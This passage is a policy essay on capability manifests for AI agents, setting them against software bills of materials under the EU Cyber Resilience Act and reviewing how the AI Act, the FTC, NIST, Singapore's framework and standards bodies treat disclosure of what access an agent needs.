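However, manufacturers have to write the SBOM but don't have to publish it. Under the Act's second annex, they must tell users where to find the SBOM only if they decide to share it (Springlex, 2024). Authorities can obtain it with a reasoned request, according to *Software bill of materials (SBOM)*, a glossary entry on the Act. A law on capability manifests could work the same way. That would answer most objections about attackers and trade secrets, but ordinary buyers would be no better informed.

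An SBOM can also meet the Act's minimum and still leave out something important, because the Act requires it to cover only top-level dependencies. A minimal SBOM for the MCP tools that changed after reinstallation in the ProbeID study would list the servers' development kit but might omit the library that apparently caused the change.

Dutta and Moharir summarize three studies of SBOMs in practice. Practitioners valued the transparency but had trouble with trust and adoption. Keeping the files up to date remained difficult, and the available tools had gaps in both producing and reading them. These findings don't show that SBOMs led buyers to choose safer products. Requiring a file doesn't achieve much until buyers have software to read it and someone whose job is to act on the result.

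Capability manifests would be harder to write than SBOMs because build tools can list many components automatically, whereas an author has to judge what access an agent might need. An important advantage of manifests is that a sandbox can enforce them and so expose omissions. An incomplete SBOM doesn't affect how the program runs.

### Voluntary publication, conditions of sale and legal duties

People who agree that vendors should publish manifests may disagree about how to make it happen. Publication can be voluntary, as it is now for Docker's sandbox kits. This takes little effort and lets formats improve quickly, but vendors with the most alarming lists have the least reason to publish them. Staufer and colleagues conclude from their index that voluntary reporting on agents is insufficient and that structured requirements may be necessary. Their conclusion concerns safety information in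 general, but information about access is unlikely to be an exception.

A store or a customer could instead refuse agents that have no manifest. OpenAI and Anthropic already require hints for tools in their directories, so requiring a list of hosts and credentials would extend that practice. Dutta and Moharir suggest that security teams use their format when buying an agent, to ask what it can access, remember and change. A customer who requires a manifest can also test, before paying, whether the agent still works when held to the limits it declares.

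Small buyers can't impose such conditions alone, but they would benefit from a store that did. Stores also compete for listings, and each might require its own format.

A legal duty to publish would cover vendors who ignore both customers and stores. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues for a related law that would require platforms to disclose which agents they block and why, and agents to identify themselves and show that somebody has authorized them. Users can't switch to a better platform, it argues, if they don't know that their current one is blocking their agent. The same reasoning applies to the access an agent needs, since buyers can't choose an agent that needs less if every vendor keeps its list private.

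That argument assumes people will use the information, and few Android users did. Companies are more likely to, because they can have software read the manifests. But there is currently no agreed vocabulary for a law to refer to and no good way to check hosted agents, and a law would give vendors a reason to over-declare. Making publication a condition of listing or purchase seems like the best of the three options for now, especially where the store or customer also enforces the manifest. A legal duty would make more sense once buyers have used one or two formats for a while and learned which entries matter.

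### What existing rules require

No current law or official guidance discussed here requires a vendor to publish a capability manifest.

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's rules for AI systems and general-purpose models apply to them, and calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary". The strictest rules cover high-risk systems, such as agents that screen job applicants. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes an amendment, in effect since July 27, 2026, that postponed those rules to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

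The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for a high-risk system to cover its purpose, accuracy, known risks, human oversight, computing needs and, where relevant, logs. The article uses the word "capabilities" to mean performance. A vendor will have to state how accurately a recruitment agent ranks candidates, but the article doesn't require a list of the mailboxes or databases that the agent needs to open.

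The European Commission's *Annex XII*, which covers general-purpose models, comes closest to an access list. It requires model developers to tell companies that build on their models how a model can interact with outside hardware or software, and which tools they need to integrate it. This information concerns the model rather than any finished agent, and the developer doesn't have to publish it. The transparency duties that began on August 2, 2026 cover other matters, which according to the European Commission include telling people when they are interacting with an AI system and adding machine-readable marks to generated content.

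Nannini and colleagues argue that vendors need an inventory of what their agents do anyway, because it determines which EU laws apply. They consider the basic compliance task to be an exhaustive list of an agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. A vendor who makes this list will already have most of the material for a manifest, which weakens the objection about cost. But this is their reading of what compliance requires, and it doesn't include publishing the list.

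Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers an agent depends on how the vendor supplies it. Nannini and colleagues expect the Act to cover a coding agent sold as a command-line program or editor extension, but a purely web-based agent may fall outside it. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 11, 2026. Even after the remaining duties begin, the software bill of materials will list an agent's components but not its access. For example, it might show that the agent includes a browser library, but not that the agent can send email without approval.

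Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. A vendor who publishes a false manifest could break this law if the falsehood is likely to mislead customers about something that matters to them, though the law doesn't require anyone to publish a manifest. In 2013 the Commission settled a case against the maker of Brightest Flashlight, an Android app that sent users' precise location to advertising networks and other companies without properly disclosing it. The prohibition encourages accuracy, but it may also discourage publication, because a vendor who says nothing about access has less to get wrong.

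The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on identity and authorization for agents, but it has not set out a manifest format. In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST asks what metadata is essential for an agent, and a list of declared needs would be one possible answer. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper received over 600 formal responses. However, Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that the planned project doesn't aim to cover external agents from untrusted sources, which are the agents whose needs a buyer would most want to see.

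Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary guidance for organizations that deploy agents. It advises them to limit an agent's access to tools and data before deployment, which leaves the operator to work out what access to grant. A manifest from the vendor could make this easier, but the framework doesn't require one.

### Standards bodies

The Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) is the industry body closest to the subject because it hosts MCP. It has working groups on security, identity, governance and monitoring. Its executive director, Mazin Gilbert, argues that a signed permission list would help all four. He says the governance group, for example, wants permissions that people can version and audit. Gilbert was writing in support of Docker's specification, and Docker is a paying member of AAIF. However, Docker has promised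 the specification to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, not AAIF.

Other bodies work on how an agent proves who it is and what somebody has authorized it to do. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST that people and agents expect more detail from identity systems than the systems can yet provide. Better identity standards would help a service decide whether to accept an agent's request, but they describe what the agent may do rather than what it needs. The Internet Engineering Task Force has proposals for agent files but no agreed standard.

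In Europe, the standards organizations CEN, CENELEC and ETSI are turning the general requirements of the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act into technical ones. A company that follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. An access list in one of these standards could therefore spread quickly even if it remained optional. The most relevant draft is prEN 18282, on the cybersecurity of AI systems. Nannini and colleagues expect it to address where a system should enforce limits on an agent's privileges.

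The Cyber Resilience Act's standards are less promising. As of April 2026, none of the 26 standards planned for particular product types covered AI agents, and the group working on browsers had agreed to leave out browsers with agent features. Vendors will have to use the general standards. Most of these are due on October 30, 2027, six weeks before the Act's main duties begin.
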